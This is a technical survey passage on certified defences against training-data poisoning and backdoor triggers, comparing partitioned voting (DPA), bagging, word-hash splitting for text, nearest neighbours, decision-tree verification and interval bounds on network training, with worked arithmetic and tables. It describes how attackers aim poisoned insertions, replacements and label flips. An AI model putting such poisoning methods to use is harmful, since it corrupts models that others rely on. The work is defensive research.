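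If the attack uses no trigger, adding noise to bagging helps only when the attacker makes small changes. When the attacker could alter one pixel in each of 1% of the MNIST training images, BagFlip, which adds noise to bagging, certified 46.20% of the test images, and bagging alone certified none. When the attacker could rewrite 0.27% of the training images completely, bagging alone certified 85.45% and BagFlip 74.50%.

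### Splitting texts by words

For text, a deterministic vote can defend against triggers made of words. TextGuard, which Hengzhi Pei and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a hash to assign every word to one of several groups. It splits each training text into one fragment per group and trains a separate model on each group's fragments. It splits a test text the same way, and the models vote.

A trigger word always falls into the same group, both in training and at test time. A two-word trigger can therefore affect at most two models, however many training texts contain it. If nine models vote seven to two, no two-word trigger can change the result, by the same arithmetic as for DPA. However, each model sees only some of the words and loses much of their context.

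Splitting texts by words does not protect against changed labels. If an attacker adds a trigger to a text and changes its label, every fragment of that text goes into its group with the wrong label. The word split alone guarantees only that the trigger words make no difference, so a defender who also distrusts the labels has to divide whole training texts among the groups, as DPA does.

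## Deterministic certificates without a partitioned ensemble

A company that already runs a single classifier may want a guarantee about that classifier rather than an ensemble that would replace it. This requires working out what the learning algorithm would have predicted after every allowed change to its training data. For nearest neighbours this takes one line of arithmetic, and for small decision trees it takes seconds or minutes. For neural networks, researchers have had to choose between loose bounds and very small or idealised models.

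### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It gives a new input the most common label among the k training examples most similar to that input. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that this is already a majority vote, with single training examples as the voters.

Inserting an example close to the test input pushes the most distant neighbour out of the k. Removing a neighbour lets the next closest example in, and replacing one also swaps at most one member of the group. So e changes in the bagging count, where a replacement costs one, take at most e votes from the winner and give at most e to a rival. If the winner has s₁ votes and the runner-up s₂, the certified radius is

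⌈(s₁ − s₂ + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where the outer brackets mean rounding up, and t is 1 if the winner would also win a tie and 0 if not. The certificate covers insertions, removals and replacements in any mixture. Training examples at equal distances need a fixed ranking, such as one based on a hash of each example, so that poison cannot change the order of the clean ones.

Suppose a spam filter uses k = 11, and eight of the emails closest to a new advertisement are spam. The spammer can insert near-copies of the advertisement labelled not spam. Each copy can push a spam email out of the 11 nearest, so the vote can go from 8–3 to 7–4, then 6–5, then 5–6. The radius is therefore two, for replacements as well as insertions. With the same lead of five votes, DPA guarantees the prediction against two insertions but only one replacement, because a replacement can affect two parts.

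A variant called radius nearest neighbours takes votes from every training example within a fixed distance. Inserting an example doesn't push another out of the vote, and removing one doesn't bring another in, so each insertion or removal narrows the lead by at most one. With a vote of 8–3, the prediction survives any four insertions or removals, but still only two replacements.

The variant also allows a collective certificate. For example, suppose an attacker can replace three training emails and wants to change the predictions for two test emails, one classified as spam and one as not spam, each with a lead of five votes. The three new emails can add at most three votes against each prediction, so changing either one also requires removing at least two votes for its winning label. The winning labels differ, so no removed email can count against both predictions, and changing both would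 take at least four removals. The attacker can make only three, so at least one prediction will stay the same, although separate certificates would guarantee neither.

Jia and colleagues compared these methods with bagging and DPA at similar clean accuracy. They described each image by the directions of its edges, using a fixed formula that poison cannot affect. With 1,000 arbitrarily poisoned MNIST images, radius neighbours had a certified accuracy 22.9 points above bagging and 40.8 points above DPA. The DPA ensemble had 2,500 parts and so could not certify anything against more than 625 replacements. Its certified accuracy here must therefore be zero, which puts radius neighbours at about 41% and bagging at about 18%. The collective certificate, which the other two methods did not have, accounts for 15.1 points of radius neighbours' lead. The edge-feature models of Wang and colleagues later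 let DPA catch up.

The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour vote depends on how well it measures similarity, and simple edge features do this poorly for photographs. Replacing them with features from CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 43 points at 500 poisoned images. The certificate then depends on nobody having poisoned CLIP's own training data.

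### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than some threshold. The learning algorithm picks the test that best separates the classes, splits the data by that test and repeats the process on each part. Removing one training example can change which test is picked, and so change the tree below it.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs a program on a description of many possible inputs at once. Each step may add cases that could never occur, but it must not lose any that could. The paper's tool, Antidote, uses a pair ⟨T, n⟩ to represent every training set obtainable from T by removing up to n examples.

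In their example, T has 13 points on a line, each white or black, and up to two of them may be malicious. Checking every case separately would mean training 92 trees. The best test is whether a point's value is at most 10, which puts seven white and two black points on one side and four black points on the other. To classify the number 5, Antidote works as follows:

1. For each candidate test, compute the best and worst score it could have with up to two points missing. Keep every test that could be the best one. In this example the threshold of 10 gives a best split whichever two points are missing.
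2. Keep only the training points on the same side as the test input. The rest of the tree does not matter for this prediction. Here nine points remain, and up to two of them may still be missing.
3. Repeat this until the tree reaches its maximum depth, then compute the range of possible shares for each class. White has 5/7 of the points if two white ones are missing and all of them if the two black ones are. Its lowest share is above the highest possible share for black, 2/7, so the prediction is certified.

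When several tests could be the best, Antidote can merge the resulting descriptions into one, but this loses a lot of information. In one example from the paper, merging two sets of five points, each with at most one missing, gives a set of nine points with up to five missing. Antidote can also follow each case separately, which is more precise but much slower. On black-and-white images of 1s and 7s, with trees of depth three and 64 suspect images, following each case separately certified 52 of 100 test images, at an average of 32 seconds each. Merging certified 15, at 0.7 seconds each.

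On the greyscale version of the same task, trees of depth two were 97.6% accurate, and Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images against 64 malicious insertions among 13,007 training images. Each certificate covers more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets, but bagging certified nearly all test images on this task against 50 replacements. Tree depth is the main obstacle because, with the separate cases, the average time on the black-and-white images rose from half a second at depth two to more than 15 minutes at depth four.

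Antidote's certificate covers removal only. It proves that the prediction would have been the same without the attacker's contributions to the training set, so it suits a defender who suspects past insertions. It does not cover future insertions, changed labels or examples that an attacker has deleted.

### Intervals around a network's parameters

A neural network learns by gradient descent: it processes the data in batches, and after each batch it adjusts its parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, follow every possible run of this process at once by keeping a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The procedure has four steps:

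1. Start from the network's initial parameters, which the attacker cannot change. Each interval has width zero.
2. For each example in the next batch, compute the range of gradients it could produce with parameters anywhere in their intervals. This uses interval arithmetic, in which a weight between 1 and 2 times a signal between 3 and 4 gives a result between 3 and 8.
3. Combine these ranges into a lowest and a highest possible average gradient for the batch, allowing for up to n poisoned examples.
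4. Lower each parameter's lower limit by the learning rate times the highest gradient, and its upper limit by the learning rate times the lowest. Then continue with the next batch.

The final intervals form a box that contains every set of parameters an allowed attack could have produced. A prediction is certified if the predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the box, which the defender checks with the same interval arithmetic. The whole calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

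For step 3, Sosnin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A bounded attacker can alter up to n existing examples, but only by a limited amount per feature or label. This case needs no change to the training procedure. An unbounded attacker can remove up to n examples and add up to n arbitrary ones. A single extreme example could then produce a gradient of any size, so the defender has to clip every component of every example's gradient to between −κ and κ. For a batch of b examples, the highest possible average is

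(1/b) · (sum of the b − n largest upper limits + nκ).

To compute the upper limit, the formula replaces the n smallest gradients with n copies of the largest permitted gradient. For the lower limit, it replaces the n largest gradients with n copies of the smallest permitted gradient.

Suppose a batch of five examples gives gradients of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 for one parameter, with κ = 1 and one poisoned example. The clean average is 0.1. Poisoning could raise it to at most (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 + 1)/5 = 0.36 or lower it to no less than (0.3 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.3 − 1)/5 = −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter's interval is 0.056 wide after one step. Large batches give better certificates because one example among thousands affects the average far less.

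The certificate for insertions and removals also assumes that all other examples stay in their batches. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, since one insertion at the start of the data can shift all the later examples. A defender could ensure it by assigning examples to batches with a hash, much as DPA assigns them to parts. The bound allows n poisoned examples in every batch, but the defender cannot know how the attacker spread them across batches, so the certificate covers only n poisoned examples in the whole data set.

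### Why the intervals widen

Step 4 adds the learning rate times the width of the gradient's range to the width of each parameter's interval, so an interval can never shrink. In real training, a parameter that is too high usually gets a gradient that pulls it back down. Interval arithmetic ignores this connection and combines the highest value of the parameter with the most harmful gradient from anywhere in the box. It also chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose the same n for all of them. Wider intervals then produce wider gradient ranges in the next step. Useful certificates therefore tend to need large batches and few passes over the data, and they get worse as the network gets deeper.

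The experiments reflect these limits:

- On household electricity data, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units kept an informative bound on its prediction error even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example.
- On retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues certified only the fine-tuning of a network's final layer, with 6,000 scans per batch. About 600 scans in a batch could have wrong labels before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the network before fine-tuning. When the attacker could also change the scans arbitrarily, the bounds were weaker.
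- On driving videos, they fine-tuned the last few layers of a network that predicts steering angles and bounded its error under small changes to the recorded angles.
- On MNIST with flipped labels, they first reduced each image to 32 numbers. The certificates took seconds to compute, compared with about 20 hours for a DPA ensemble of 3,000 models, but DPA certified more at every attack size.

The MNIST result is the most direct comparison with voting, and voting does better on everything except compute. MNIST is also a hard case for intervals, because interval bounds are especially loose for the usual loss function for problems with many classes.

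Because each batch is treated separately, the bound also holds against an attacker who watches the training and chooses new poison as it proceeds. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies this kind of attacker for simpler learners, namely mean estimators and binary linear classifiers. It bounds the worst-case total damage rather than the effect on individual predictions, and uses the bound to choose how much regularisation or noise to use.

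### Analysing many steps together

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) replaces the intervals with a mixed-integer programme that contains the attacker's choices and the training steps as constraints. It also gives a separate bound for removal, which needs no clipping and is computed by dropping the n examples with the smallest (or largest) gradients and averaging the rest. A company could use this bound to keep its model online while requests to delete personal data are pending, as long as each prediction has a certificate against that many removals.

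They tested the programme on 128 points in two interlocking crescents, with a classifier of ten parameters, 14 training batches and one flipped label. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals and the computing time.

| Batches analysed together | Interval arithmetic | Linear approximation | Exact programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 (2 seconds) | 311.3 (66 seconds) | 198.5 (5 minutes) |
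| 5 | – | 243.7 (86 seconds) | 52.2 (15 hours) |
| 14 (all) | – | 207.7 (3 minutes) | 15.3 (54 minutes) |

Even an exact analysis of each step leaves wide intervals if only each parameter's separate range carries over to the next step. Most of the improvement comes from analysing all the steps together. Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model for every possible label flip and found that at least one model reached each end of each interval, so the intervals cannot be narrower. Some predictions near the class boundary still had no certificate, although no flip changed them, because the box formed by the intervals contains combinations of parameters that no single flip produces.

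FullCert, which Lorenz and colleagues introduced in 2024, also carries intervals through training. Sosnin and colleagues, who work on a competing method, say that FullCert and its mixed-integer successor cover only bounded changes to examples, not insertion or removal. However, the attacker can make these changes to all the training examples at once. No vote count over parts or subsamples can certify against that, because every model's data would change. The successor solves one training step at a time, the setting that gave the widest intervals in the table.

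*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* presents certificates for standard training that are sound and complete, meaning that they cover a prediction exactly when no allowed attack can change it. Exact certification is likely to keep requiring a lot of computation, however. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can only change labels and knows only that the victim will use a linear classifier. They prove that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-complete even in this case, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for all data sets. Their method computes lower and upper bounds instead.

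### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Extremely wide networks are easier to analyse than ordinary ones. As width grows, training by gradient descent comes to depend only on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. With a suitable loss, the trained network is then equivalent to a support vector machine, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels.

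Sabanayagam and colleagues use this in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). The attacker chooses which labels to flip, and the learner then chooses the best weights for the flipped labels, so one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The paper replaces the inner problem with the conditions that the best weights must satisfy. These conditions contain products of variables, which the paper rewrites exactly as linear constraints. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme whose solution shows whether any attack of the given size succeeds.

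This certificate covers only label flips. A related method in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers changes to the features of existing examples, including backdoors. Neither covers insertion or removal. Both results describe an idealised network, and Sosnin and colleagues object that the feature certificates are deterministic only if the network is infinitely wide.

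Single-learner certificates can also be combined with voting. EnsembleCert, the label-flip method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, analyses each wide network in a partitioned ensemble and combines the results.

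## Certified radius and accuracy compared

DPA assigns examples to models with a hash, while bagging draws them at random. Published experiments on the two methods also use different networks, different amounts of data per model and different ways of counting changes to the training set. This section therefore starts with a calculation that holds these three factors equal, then covers the experiments.

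### Equal data and equal votes

The table applies the certificates of Levine and Feizi and of Jia and colleagues to a hypothetical vote on one test image. The training set has 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10, and each model trains on 500 of them, so DPA has 100 parts. The winning class gets 60% of the models' votes, the runner-up gets 20%, and the rest go to other classes. In the last column, the defender has trained 1,000 models, of which 600 vote for the winner and 200 for the runner-up, and divides an error probability of 0.001 among 10,000 test inputs and ten classes.

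| Attack | DPA, 100 models | Bagging, vote shares known exactly | Bagging, 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | 20 | 33 | 21 |
| Removals only | 20 | 51 | 26 |
| Insertions and removals in any mixture | 20 | 33 | 21 |
| Replacements | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Label flips | 20 | 22 | 12 |

(The DPA values drop by one if the runner-up wins ties. The last row assumes a hash that ignores labels, such as the sum of the pixel values.)

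The third row compares both methods by symmetric difference. For a given total of insertions and removals, pure insertion is the hardest attack for bagging, so bagging's insertion radius also holds for any mixture of the two. If the defender knew the vote shares exactly, bagging would have the larger radius under either way of counting, for reasons that differ from row to row.

DPA is weak against insertions because the attacker can aim each new example at a part whose model votes for the winner. Twenty insertions turn 60 votes against 20 into a tie at 40. In bagging, the attacker can't choose which subsamples a new example enters. Poisoned subsamples therefore take votes from all classes in proportion, and the clean ones still favour the winner by three to one. A tie requires poison in 28.6% of the subsamples. The winner then has 42.9% of the votes, and so does the runner-up, with 14.3%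 from clean subsamples and 28.6% from poisoned ones. Each new example enters about 1% of the subsamples, so 29 examples would be enough if no subsample contained more than one of them. Some do, so the attacker needs 34.

Removals widen the gap because they give the runner-up no new votes in bagging, so the attacker has to eliminate 40% of all subsamples. In DPA, a part that loses an example still trains a model that votes. The defender does not know how that model will vote and has to assume that it votes for the runner-up.

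For replacements, the proofs for DPA and bagging both assume that an affected model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, but one replacement can change two of DPA's models. A label flip changes only one, and DPA's result for label flips (20) is close to bagging's (22).

Bagging then loses most of its lead because the vote shares must be estimated. If the winner gets 600 of 1,000 votes and the runner-up gets 200, the defender can conclude only that the winner's true share is at least 51.1% and the runner-up's is at most 27.7%. This shrinks the usable margin from 40 percentage points to 23.4. Training 10,000 models would raise the replacement radius from 12 to 19. With 100 models, as many as DPA trains, the bounds would be about 32% for the winner and 48% for the runner-up, so the procedure would abstain.

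So bagging needs ten times as much training as DPA to come out slightly ahead on this image, and it falls behind on label flips. Finite Aggregation with the same amount of training would not improve much on DPA. Suppose there are 1,000 models, each example is in ten of them, and votes are spread across the models at random. About six of the 1,000 parts would then feed only models that vote for the winner, and about 20 more would feed nine such models and one that votes for a third class. An attacker could poison these parts first, so the radius would stay at 20.

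The margin lost to estimation depends strongly on how one-sided the vote is. If all 1,000 models agree, the loss is less than four points, and bagging certifies 65 replacements, while DPA with 100 parts certifies at most 25. Bagging therefore does best on easy inputs and worst on those where the models often disagree, which make up most of CIFAR-10.

### The case for partitioning

Levine and Feizi considered random selection themselves and argued that partitioning gives up very little. In their example there are 60,000 training examples, each model sees 50 labels, and the attacker flips 200 labels. If every model draws its labels at random, the probability that a model sees at least one flipped label is

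1 − C(59,800, 50) / C(60,000, 50) = 0.154.

With 1,200 disjoint parts, the attacker can at worst choose flips in 200 different parts, which affects 200/1,200 = 0.167 of the models. To be safe, a prediction needs a vote margin of twice the share of models affected, which is 30.8 points with random selection and 33.3 with partitioning. Partitioning therefore needs 2.5 points more margin, but the defender can count the votes exactly with a finite number of models. In the 60-to-20 example, estimating the votes reduced the margin by more than 16 points.

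The argument is sound for this attack, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that there are few flips compared with parts, so that two flips rarely fall in the same random subsample. With 600 flips, the attacker can alter half of the 1,200 parts, which leaves even a unanimous vote with no margin. Under random selection, the same 600 flips would put a flipped label in only 39.5% of the subsamples, and a unanimous vote could withstand about 825 flips if the vote shares were known.

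The second condition is that each change affects only one part. Levine and Feizi's example uses label flips "for simplicity", and for these DPA needs only a slightly larger margin than random selection. If the attacker instead replaces 200 whole images, up to 400 parts can change, and DPA needs a margin of 66.7 points, while random selection still needs 30.8.

### Infinite Aggregation

Finite Aggregation connects the deterministic and randomised defences. It splits the training set into kd parts and trains kd models, each on d of those parts. Wang and colleagues call the ideal vote, as d goes to infinity, Infinite Aggregation. With random hash functions, every possible subset of the training set eventually appears, and each example enters a given subset with probability 1/k, independently of the others. Infinite Aggregation is the same classifier as the binomial selection that Chen and colleagues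 studied in their 2020 paper on sampling schemes.

Random selection approximates this vote by sampling, and Finite Aggregation approximates it with a fixed, structured collection of subsets. DPA is the coarsest version, with d = 1.

Wang and colleagues also carried their certificate over to the ideal vote. Write v(c) for the share of votes for class c, and v(c | x) for its share among the models trained on example x. Removing x carries the charge 1 + v(c | x) − v(c′ | x), and inserting any new example carries the charge 1 + v(c) − v(c′). Ignoring ties, the prediction c is safe against R changes if, for every rival c′,

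(1/k) · (sum of the R largest charges) ≤ v(c) − v(c′).

Certificates for random selection use only the overall vote shares. This certificate also uses the votes of the models trained on each example. Wang and colleagues suggest that such detail may partly explain why DPA tends to do better than random selection in experiments.

The arithmetic does not support that explanation. The attacker can insert as many new examples as the budget allows, and each carries a charge of at least 1 + g, where g is the vote margin, so the radius cannot exceed kg/(1 + g). For k = 100 and a vote of 60% to 20%, the limit is 28, and detail about individual examples can only lower it. The certificate for binomial selection uses only the margin, yet it gives 33 for the same classifier because it counts a subset with several poisoned examples once, whereas the charges count it once for each poisoned example. DPA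 also uses no extra detail, since with d = 1 every model that votes for the winner carries the full charge of 2. If DPA does better in practice, the more likely reason is that it has no estimation error.

### The published figures for CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues consider DPA better than random selection, based on results on CIFAR-10. In their comparison, DPA certifies more than 46% of the test images at 10 poisoned examples and about 34% at 20. Random selection, as tested by Jia and colleagues and in the 2020 paper on sampling schemes, certifies less than 40% at 10 and less than 25% at 20, with an error probability of 0.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore tested Finite Aggregation only against DPA.

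The first DPA figure, 46.44%, comes from an ensemble with 50 parts, and the second, 34.01%, comes from one with 250. A defender has to choose one ensemble before knowing the size of the attack, but this matters little here, because the 250-part ensemble gives 44.31% at 10 changes and would still be ahead in both comparisons.

The way of counting matters more. For random selection, ten poisoned examples may be ten replacements, which DPA counts as 20 changes. Converted to replacements, the comparison looks like this:

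| Defence | 10 replacements | 20 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, 50 parts | 19.36% | 0% |
| DPA, 250 parts | 34.01% | 18.99% |
| Random selection | below 40% | below 25% |

DPA's lead has gone, and random selection may be ahead. The sources plot its results only as curves, so the exact difference is unclear.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bagging covers a somewhat more general attacker, but reply that every method can handle insertions, supposedly the most practical threat. Choosing that threat is reasonable, but a fair test would also use bagging's certificate for insertions, which covers more changes at the same margin than the certificate used for the published curves. With 500 images per model, certifying against ten replacements requires a margin of 19.0 points, while ten insertions require only 10.5. For 20 changes, the requirements are 36.3 and 22.1 points. Images with margins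 between the two requirements would count as certified against insertions under bagging, but the published comparison leaves them out.

The base classifiers differ as well. DPA used Network-in-Network models trained on 1,000 or 200 images each. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 ResNet-20 networks on 500 images each, and Chen and colleagues trained 500 larger ResNet-18 networks. A network that learns more from a few hundred images widens the vote margin under either method, so part of any difference in results may come from the network.

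### Hash bagging as a controlled test

The most direct evidence comes from the hash bagging paper by Chen and colleagues (2022), which keeps the ensemble the same and changes only how the subsamples are chosen. With N training examples and subsamples of size s, each hash function yields m = ⌊N/s⌋ disjoint subsamples. Model g, counting from 0, uses hash function number ⌊g/m⌋ and trains on every example whose hash leaves the same remainder as g when divided by m.

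Suppose there are six examples and the defender wants three models with about three examples each, so m = 2. The first hash function splits the examples into an even and an odd group, which train models 0 and 1. The second function splits them differently. Its even group trains model 2, and its odd group is unused.

Within the models of one hash function, an attack with r_ins insertions, r_del removals and r_mod replacements can affect at most

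r_ins + r_del + 2r_mod

models, for the same reason as in DPA. If the ensemble uses h hash functions, the attack can affect up to h times as many models. Doubling the number of models beyond m therefore doubles both the votes and the attacker's reach, and the radius hardly changes. Chen and colleagues found that robustness rises with the number of models until every example trains exactly one of them, then declines slightly. That peak is DPA, so more overlap does not bring larger certificates.

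One comparison of hashed and random subsamples used four data sets: records from a bank's telephone marketing, electricity prices, Fashion-MNIST (60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. The first two have two classes and use simple classifiers, while the image tasks use Network-in-Network models. On the images, each of the G models trains on 1/G of the data, so the hashed ensemble is plain DPA.

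The published tables list both methods under the same attack budgets, but a replacement counts as two units of the budget with hashing and one with random subsamples. The following table therefore counts replacements for both methods. It gives certified accuracies using 100 models, with one certificate per input. The columns for random subsamples use the certificate of Jia and colleagues.

| Replacements | Fashion-MNIST, hashed | Fashion-MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, hashed | CIFAR-10, random |
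|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.16% | 69.58% | 45.71% | 13.95% |
| 10 | 77.97% | 66.60% | 30.08% | 10.50% |
| 15 | 71.73% | 64.05% | 16.94% | 7.94% |
| 20 | 62.79% | 61.03% | 6.34% | 5.67% |
| 25 | 1.47% | 57.46% | 0.01% | 3.64% |
| 30 | 0% | 53.63% | 0% | 2.33% |

With the same number of models, the hashed ensemble certifies more images than the random ensemble against up to 20 replacements. On CIFAR-10, it certifies about three times as many against five or ten replacements. At 25 replacements, which count as 50 changes, the hashed ensemble reaches its limit and its certified accuracy collapses. The random ensemble can certify up to 40 replacements when all its models agree, which they often do on Fashion-MNIST.

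A smaller ensemble shifts the comparison further in favour of hashing. With 50 models and five replacements, hashing certifies 47.05% of the CIFAR-10 images and random subsampling 15.01%. Even a unanimous vote gives random subsampling a radius of only ten, because 50 votes leave the true vote shares very uncertain. On the two-class tasks with 40 models and one replaced record, hashing certifies 76.79% for bank and 76.25% for electricity, while random subsampling certifies 10.49% and 68.92%. The electricity models agree with one another much more often, so estimating the vote shares reduces their certified accuracy less.

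The hashed columns apply to twice as many insertions or removals as replacements. At 20 insertions on Fashion-MNIST, hashing gives a certified accuracy of 77.97%. The random certificate guarantees at least 61.03%, its value for 20 replacements, and a calculation for insertions alone would raise that somewhat.

In all eight settings, the hashed and random ensembles classify exactly the same number of test inputs correctly when there is no poison. Ensembles trained on different subsamples are unlikely to match all eight times, so the tables probably apply different certificates to a single set of votes. If so, they compare the certificates without other differences between the ensembles, but provide no evidence about which kind of subsampling is more accurate. In a separate plot, the two kinds are about equally accurate, and hashing varies less from run to run.

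Random subsampling does far worse if the attacker knows which subsamples were drawn. With 100 known subsamples of Fashion-MNIST, it certifies 73.21% of the images against five replacements but none against ten, because ten well-chosen images can affect more than half of the models. The probabilistic certificate, which assumes that the draw stays secret, still covers 66.60% at ten replacements. This image result, from Chen and colleagues, contradicts their conclusion that the probabilistic certificate is the weakest of those they tried on random subsamples.

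The experiments and the calculation both show that disjoint parts give larger certificates on most inputs when the defender can train about a hundred models and the attack is well below the ceiling. Random selection has better bounds in principle, but achieving them takes many more models or nearly unanimous votes. DPA's advantage in published tests therefore comes mainly from the difficulty of estimating random selection's votes with a limited number of models, and a better way of estimating them would reduce that advantage.

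### Certifying a whole test set

All these figures apply to an attacker who can poison the training set differently for each test input. Chen and colleagues' main contribution is a collective certificate for voting ensembles, which applies to an attacker who must use the same poisoned set for all test inputs.

Suppose three models vote on three test inputs. Model 1 is wrong only on input 1, model 2 only on input 2, and model 3 only on input 3, so the majority is correct on every input by two votes to one. An attacker who controls one model can overturn any single prediction, so certifying each prediction separately guarantees none of them. But the attacker cannot overturn all three at once, because the controlled model was already wrong on one input and changing its vote there does not change the result.

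For a real ensemble, the search for the worst attack becomes an integer programme. It has one variable A_g for each model, equal to 1 if the attacker controls the model and 0 if not. For a test input x with original winner c, let n_c(x) be the number of votes for c and f_g(x) the vote of model g. After the attack, the vote counts are at worst

V_x(c) = n_c(x) − (number of controlled models with f_g(x) = c),

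V_x(c′) = n_c′(x) + (number of controlled models with f_g(x) ≠ c′).

The programme chooses the variables so as to maximise the number of test inputs for which some rival c′ satisfies

V_x(c) < V_x(c′) + ½ · 1[c′ < c].

The half vote breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class. The only constraint is that the attacker controls at most r_ins + r_del + 2r_mod of the models for each hash function. Subtracting the maximum number of predictions the attacker can change from the number of test inputs gives the number guaranteed to stay the same under any single attack. For certified accuracy, the defender counts only inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly.

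The result is exact if the defender knows nothing about the models except their votes, because an attacker could insert examples whose hashes assign them to exactly the chosen models. The same approach works for random subsamples that the attacker knows, but it needs a variable for every training example. With 50 models and 50,000 examples, hashing reduces the number of possible settings of the variables from 2^50,000 to 2^50.

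That is still a hard problem. A solver finished the two-class tasks within about 100 seconds, but for the image tasks, Chen and colleagues allowed two seconds per test input, and the solver often had to stop with a loose bound. They got better results by splitting the test set into small groups, solving each group separately and adding up the damage. This lets the attacker use the full budget in every group, so the total can overstate the damage but never understate it, and the certificate remains valid. Groups of one give the ordinary certificate for single inputs, and larger groups improve on it until they become too hard to solve in the time allowed.

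For CIFAR-10 with 50 models, certified accuracy comes out as follows:

| Insertions or removals | Each input separately | Whole test set, with time limit | Small groups, with time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.64% | 59.85% | 61.47% |
| 10 | 47.05% | 48.48% | 51.13% |
| 15 | 33.39% | 34.34% | 37.33% |
| 20 | 19.61% | 20.07% | 22.34% |

At ten changes the gain is about four points, slightly more than Finite Aggregation gained over DPA at the same attack size, and it requires no retraining. On Fashion-MNIST with 50 models, grouping raises certified accuracy at ten changes from 82.46% to 83.85%. The gain is smaller because fewer predictions were at risk before grouping.

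For a single insertion or removal, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of zero on MNIST in all their settings, at most 0.70 points on the traffic signs and at most 0.96 points on CIFAR-10. The gap also affects how much Finite Aggregation seems to help. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, its lead over DPA at one change is 1.07 points when each input has its own certificate, but only 0.55 points for the test set as a whole, where the attacker has to commit to one poisoned training set.

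A collective certificate guarantees that at least a certain number of predictions will stay the same under attack, but it does not identify which ones. This is useful to a company that cares about its overall error rate. A bank dealing with a dishonest loan applicant still needs a certificate for that one application, because the attacker would use every allowed change to the training data to alter that decision.

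## Failure probability, reproducibility and retraining in use

All the comparisons so far used a fixed training set and a test set of known size. But a spam filter in daily use classifies new emails for as long as it runs, and its owner retrains it as training emails are added and removed.

### Errors that accumulate over queries

A deterministic certificate is valid for every input, so the defender can issue as many as needed. Bagging's 99.9% guarantee covers only a test set of known size, because Jia and colleagues divide the allowed error equally among the inputs. Wang and colleagues object that a deployed system may receive an unlimited number of inputs, so the total error "inevitably accumulates".

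Dividing an error of 0.1% among 10,000 inputs allows each input an error of one in ten million. If the defender keeps this allowance for 10 million inputs, the bound on the chance of at least one wrong certificate rises to 100%, which guarantees nothing. (The expected number of wrong certificates is still at most one.)

The defender can avoid this by planning for 10 million inputs from the start and allowing each an error probability of one in ten billion, which widens the estimates only a little. The table gives the certified radius, counted in replaced training examples, for two votes among 1,000 models from earlier sections. One is a unanimous vote on MNIST with subsamples of 100 examples, and the other is a vote of 600 to 200 on CIFAR-10 with subsamples of 500.

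| Inputs sharing the 0.1% | Unanimous: winner's lower limit | Unanimous: radius | 600 to 200: usable margin | 600 to 200: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98.2% | 393 | 23.4 points | 12 |
| 10 million | 97.5% | 385 | 20.0 points | 10 |
| 10 billion | 96.8% | 377 | 17.1 points | 8 |

The number of models needed to keep the same limits grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. When the vote is unanimous, 1,375 models give the same limits for 10 million inputs as 1,000 models give for 10,000.

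The defender can keep the total error within the allowed limit without knowing how many inputs will come. If the input in position t gets a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the allowed error, the shares never add up to more than 1. The certificates get slightly smaller over time, but the ten-millionth input would still get a radius of 367 from a unanimous vote.

The objection is stronger when votes are close. The radius for the 600-to-200 vote shrinks by a third between the first and last rows of the table, and closer votes become abstentions.

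The guarantee also assumes that the inputs do not depend on which subsamples the defender drew. Someone who can query the system repeatedly could search for an input on which these 1,000 models agree far more than the ideal ensemble would. Dividing the error by the number of queries does not cover such a search. The defender could instead divide the error among all possible inputs, but the MNIST format allows 256⁷⁸⁴ images. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models would then certify nothing, and a unanimous vote of 10,000 would certify 95 replacements instead of 412.

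### The ideal vote and the models that answer

DPA's theorem applies to the actual models that answer a query, whereas bagging's applies to an ideal vote over all possible subsamples, even though the actual answers come from a finite sample of models.

Suppose the winning class's true vote share on an MNIST image is 98.2%, and an attacker replaces 390 training images, just within the certified radius of 393. In the worst case, the class's share falls to 50.3%, so it still wins the ideal vote, as the certificate guarantees. But if the defender trains 1,000 new models on the poisoned data and just counts their votes, the wrong class wins about 40% of the time. The full procedure of Jia and colleagues would almost always abstain instead, so an attacker within the certified radius can still prevent the defender from getting an answer. A new set of 1,000 models is almost certain to return the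 original class only if the attacker replaces fewer than about 250 images.

This gap matters less to a defender who suspects the training data was already poisoned. In that case, the certificate shows what the ideal vote on the clean data would have been, and the defender can use that information without training a second ensemble.

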